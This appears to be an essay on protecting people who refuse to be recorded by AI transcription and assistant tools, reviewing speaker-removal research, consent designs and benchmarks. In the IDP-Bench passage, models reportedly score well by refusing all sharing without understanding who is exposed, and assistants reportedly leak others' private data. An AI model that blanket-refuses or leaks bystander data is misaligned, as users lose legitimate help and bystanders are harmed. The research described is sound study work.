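According to Su, Yan and Le (2026), in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, no popular conferencing platform let its AI transcription ignore particular speakers. They built an add-on for a speech model that does this. It takes five samples of each refuser's voice, a few seconds long, and estimates moment by moment how closely the audio matches that voice. Where the match is close, it scrambles the information about the words but keeps the information about who is speaking. The transcript can then show that someone spoke from second 10 to second 15 without showing what they said, so readers don't mistake the gap for silence.

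| | English meetings | Mandarin meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers' words in the transcript, without the add-on | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Refusers' words in the transcript, with the add-on | 48.2% | 27.3% |
| The same, in stretches where only refusers speak | 48.1% | 16.9% |
| Other speakers' error rate, without and with the add-on | 48.9%, 50.1% | 49.1%, 51.4% |

(The Mandarin figures count characters.) The transcript loses very little of what the other speakers say, but if it contains nearly half of a refuser's English words, it doesn't respect her refusal. Some of those are common words that a colleague may also have said, but when Su and colleagues counted only rare words, 41.6% still appeared. Overlapping speech can't be the main cause in English, because just as much got through when nobody else was talking. Cutting her speech out of the audio before the speech model receives it would be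 safer, and would leave only errors in telling the speakers apart.

Telling a model to ignore somebody is also unreliable. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 recordings of a main speaker with a bystander talking in the background. They told each model to listen only to the main speaker, then asked multiple-choice questions about both. The right answer to questions about the bystander was some form of "I don't know". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall without special training, chose it 59% of the time. A system that separated the voices before transcribing them chose it 49% of the time.

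Zhan and colleagues then trained two smaller open models on thousands of such recordings. These models gave the right answer 94% and 96% of the time, and still answered more than 92% of the questions about the main speaker. Newer models may do as well without the training. But even if a model declines to discuss a bystander, it has already received her words, and the company can keep the recording.

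### Recognising the person who refuses

Su and colleagues' method needs samples of the refuser's voice, so someone who refuses because she doesn't want a company to have her voiceprint would have to supply the recordings needed to make one.

Software can avoid this by recognising the people who agreed and dropping every other voice. The people who agreed are also the easiest to ask for the written release that Illinois requires. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 people wore a recording smartwatch for seven to ten days. The researchers took a 20-second sample of each wearer's voice and labelled everybody else "Other". They also transcribed the speech of the others, whose consent the wearers had to get beforehand, but a note-taker could delete that speech.

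If the software keeps a list of refusers, a refuser it fails to recognise stays in the transcript, whereas if it keeps a list of people who agreed, it leaves out any voice it fails to recognise, and a willing speaker can lose some of her words. Such mistakes are common over a series of meetings. Vispute and colleagues used 129 office meetings to test eight systems meant to recognise people from one meeting to the next. Only 12 different people spoke, but the systems counted between 14 and 75. With a list of refusers, each extra identity could be a refuser the system failed to recognise.

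Gao and colleagues describe SITARA, a camera system that blurs every face by default and encrypts the original, so that a trusted service can restore the faces of people who consent. People can refuse without registering their faces. A friend may still recognise someone by their clothes, companions or voice.

In 2024, the company Limitless promised a default of this kind for sound. Its Pendant was a $99 microphone designed to be worn all day. According to The Verge Today's *Limitless ai pendant wearable meetings*, it had a "Consent Mode" that detected new voices and did not record them until the speakers agreed aloud. The software must still have processed some of their speech to identify a voice as new and detect a "yes". The mode was off by default, which the internet ethicist Irina Raicu called "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording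 AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*.

Limitless later relied on the wearer to ask for consent instead. Limitless' *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* tells wearers that the Pendant's light is not enough and that they must offer people a chance to consent. Limitless' *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant* tells everyone else that they can ask the wearer to switch the Pendant off, and that the app may help the wearer recognise speakers across recordings. Limitless' *Pendant*, the company's index of help articles, lists 14 titles, none of which mentions Consent Mode, so few customers can have relied on it, if it reached them at all. Meta then bought the company. In Siroker (2025), *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, the co-founder announced that Pendant sales had ended on 5 December 2025 and that existing customers would be supported through 2026.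 The service closed entirely in the European Union, Britain and five other countries.

### What the replies reveal

If an AI system deletes the words of someone who refuses consent, her colleagues' replies can still reveal what she said. A reader who sees "I'm so sorry, when does the chemotherapy start?" in the transcript can probably guess that she mentioned a cancer diagnosis.

Language models can systematically infer the missing side of a conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Ebert, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gave models one side of a conversation and had them reconstruct the other side or summarise the whole. Large models produced promising reconstructions, and models could write good summaries without reconstructing the missing turns. The paper presents this as a gain for privacy, because an app could record only its user and still produce useful notes. This does keep strangers'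 voices from reaching the company, but as models improve, deleting a refuser's words protects her less.

An AI note-taker could also delete the replies to the person who refuses, but that would remove other speakers' words from the record. In practice it may be easier to leave out the whole topic, which a person in the meeting can mark far more reliably than software can. The other speakers would then lose five minutes of the record rather than all of it.

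### Six people and an imperfect filter

In the earlier model of a six-person meeting, each of the host's five colleagues is unwilling to be recorded with probability 0.1. Suppose that all the unwilling people refuse, and that removal fails for one refuser in ten. Each colleague then has a 1% chance of staying in the recording against her will, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five is

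1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

| What a refusal does | Unwilling people who refuse | Meetings with a recording | Meetings that keep an unwilling person's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the recording | All | 59% | 0% |
| Removes her speech, with one failure in ten | All | 100% | 5% |
| Stops the recording | Half | 77% | 18% |
| Removes her speech, with no failures | Half | 100% | 23% |
| Removes her speech, with one failure in ten | Half | 100% | 25% |

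If everyone who minds says so, removing only the people who object lets the group keep every recording, with a fairly small downside. If only half do, even perfect removal leaves more people recorded against their will than a veto would, because a colleague who stops a recording also protects anyone who was too shy to object.

One failure in ten is also optimistic. In Su and colleagues' English test, nearly every refuser would probably have left something in the transcript. Even at one failure in ten, a colleague who refuses at 50 meetings a year has a better than 99% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent.

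### Whether language models notice the other people

An assistant that writes emails or manages a calendar has to work out from text, rather than voices, whose information it is handling, and language models do this unevenly. Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios for IDP-Bench, with the help of a language model, about things like group photos, contact lists and meeting notes. Most of the eight open models tested recognised shared data but had more trouble naming the other people in it. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at naming them and was correct about 80% of the time, while the largest Qwen model was correct 61–64% of the time.

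The two largest Qwen models were right more than 90% of the time about whether sharing the data would be appropriate, but the right answer was "no" in every scenario, so a model that objected to all sharing would get full marks. Hussain and colleagues checked for this and found that models were right about as often when they had identified the other people (77.3%) as they were overall (76.9%). In a rerun with 17 new scenarios, the smallest model never recognised that the data was shared, yet it always answered the question about sharing correctly. High scores on that question are therefore evidence that a model is cautious, but not that it understands who is exposed.

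The models are old, and the test only involved answering questions. Hussain and colleagues note that models in earlier research often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it.

Some newer tests cover assistants that remember things or serve several people. Chen and colleagues reviewed MuPPET, a 2026 benchmark in which assistants leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-on-one conversations. In other tests of memory shared by several users, including GateMem and PiSAs, deleting or restricting information did not always work consistently for every user. In CIMemories, which Hussain and colleagues summarise, models with a memory of their user revealed details that didn't belong in the task at rates of up to 69%, and the problem grew as tasks accumulated.

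Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and counted 118 cases in which an assistant built for one person put somebody at risk by involving others. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of these cases (27%), had only proposed one for 70, and had offered none for 16. People who never use the assistant have had the least attention, accounting for 23 of the 123 roles in the review.

### What deletion can't reach

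A company can delete a person's words and still learn about her from what remains. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how much a model could infer about a user from a single conversation. In the most extreme case, the model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, including social and medical ones. So removing names from a conversation may not hide who it is about. The same is probably true for a friend the user describes in detail.

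Genetic data has the same problem, but researchers can calculate how much one person's genome reveals about a relative's. Mathias Humbert and colleagues have proposed software that chooses which positions in a person's genome to hide before they publish it. The program keeps as much data as it can for research while limiting what the published genome reveals about each relative's. If a man with a BRCA1 variant hides that position, a reader no longer learns that his sister has a one in two chance of carrying it.

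Hiding one position may not be enough, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. The biologist James Watson released his genome in 2007 without his APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Other scientists soon pointed out that the variants around the gap could reveal which version he had. The program therefore has to hide neighbouring variants too, and the more relatives it protects, the less data it leaves for research. Because Peter and Carl are identical twins, it would have to hide everything that Carl wants hidden. A gap can also reveal something about a person, unless everybody hides the same positions.

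Masking does not protect against genealogy searches, which rely on long stretches of DNA that cousins share. If a customer hid enough of his genome to protect a third cousin from the police, he could no longer find third cousins himself, and people upload their results to find relatives.

A late refusal also fails when the recording has already been used for training. Granola lets users opt out, but Barnes & Thornburg quote its warning that it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used before you changed the setting". They add that a customer's contractual right to deletion may be unenforceable once a model has learned from the data. A company could retrain the model without the recording, but it is unlikely to do that for one person in one meeting. Holding recordings back for a month or so before training would be much cheaper, and would give people who learn about a recording late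 time to refuse.

### Separate permissions

Since a failed removal does much more damage in some uses than in others, a note-taker should ask about each use separately.

| Use | Starting position | If one person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Live help, such as captions, with nothing kept | On, after an announcement | Captions continue for anyone who needs them |
| Storage of a transcript | Off until the speakers agree | Software removes her words, or somebody writes minutes |
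| Sharing outside the meeting | Off until the people quoted agree | Her passage and the replies to it stay inside |
| Training | Off until every speaker agrees | The whole recording stays out |

Live help comes first because it affects the person who refuses least, and a deaf colleague may be unable to follow the meeting without it. A system can provide live help without keeping the recordings. Meta's *AI Glasses Legal* explains that owners of its Ray-Ban Stories glasses can use voice controls with storage turned off. Meta then deletes the voice recordings immediately after processing, doesn't use them to improve its products and doesn't show them to reviewers. However, turning storage off doesn't delete earlier recordings, and the owner makes that choice, not the people nearby.

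Removing a person who refuses is most useful when done to stored records. It works best on a video call where each participant has a separate stream. In a noisy room with one microphone, error rates are too high to promise someone that her words are gone, so it is better to offer her a short written summary that she can check.

If anyone in a recording refuses, the company should leave the entire recording out of training. Speaker separation will miss some of that person's words, the replies will reveal others, and nobody can remove them from the model later. This rule strictly requires unanimity, but the objection about hold-outs doesn't apply, because the person's colleagues get equally good notes if the company never trains on them.

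Software can ask each of the four questions only when it becomes relevant. Asking all four at the start of every meeting would soon lead to the careless clicking that critics of consent complain about. The software can wait to ask about sharing until somebody wants to share, and a company that doesn't train on meetings never has to ask about training. People also need to see the result. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a spoken memory assistant, treats visible recording, records that people can review and reliable deletion as design requirements, because the memories partly belong to people who don't use the assistant.

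A system that tracks permissions may tie every remark to the person who made it. Chen and colleagues warn that this can mean storing more identifying data for longer. A note-taker can limit this by attaching the permissions to the meeting record and deleting both together.

### Facts about absent people

A chatbot can't ask the friend with multiple sclerosis for any of these permissions, because she isn't there. Refusing to discuss her would be wrong, because the same rule would turn away the woman who wants to know whether her husband's behaviour is normal. The chatbot should use what the user tells it to answer the user's question, and the other three permissions should stay off.

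By default, then, the company wouldn't keep the friend's details after the conversation, use them in an unrelated one or train on them. The chatbot also shouldn't guess at more than the question requires. For example, it can suggest ways to help a friend with fatigue without speculating about her marriage. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. A chatbot can help with the draft without remembering who sent the messages.

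Sometimes the user has a good reason to want the assistant to remember a fact, such as her mother's allergy to penicillin. She should be able to ask for that, and the assistant should then use the fact only for her mother's care. If she wants the assistant to email somebody about her mother, it should first show her which facts each recipient would receive.

Chen and colleagues describe proposals to give stored facts an expiry date, a record of where they came from, and a way to correct or delete them. The expiry date is the most useful for absent people. To delete everything about the friend at her request, the company would first need a file of which facts in users' conversations concern her, and that file would be a dossier on someone who never signed up. If the company deletes conversations after a few weeks, it doesn't need the file.
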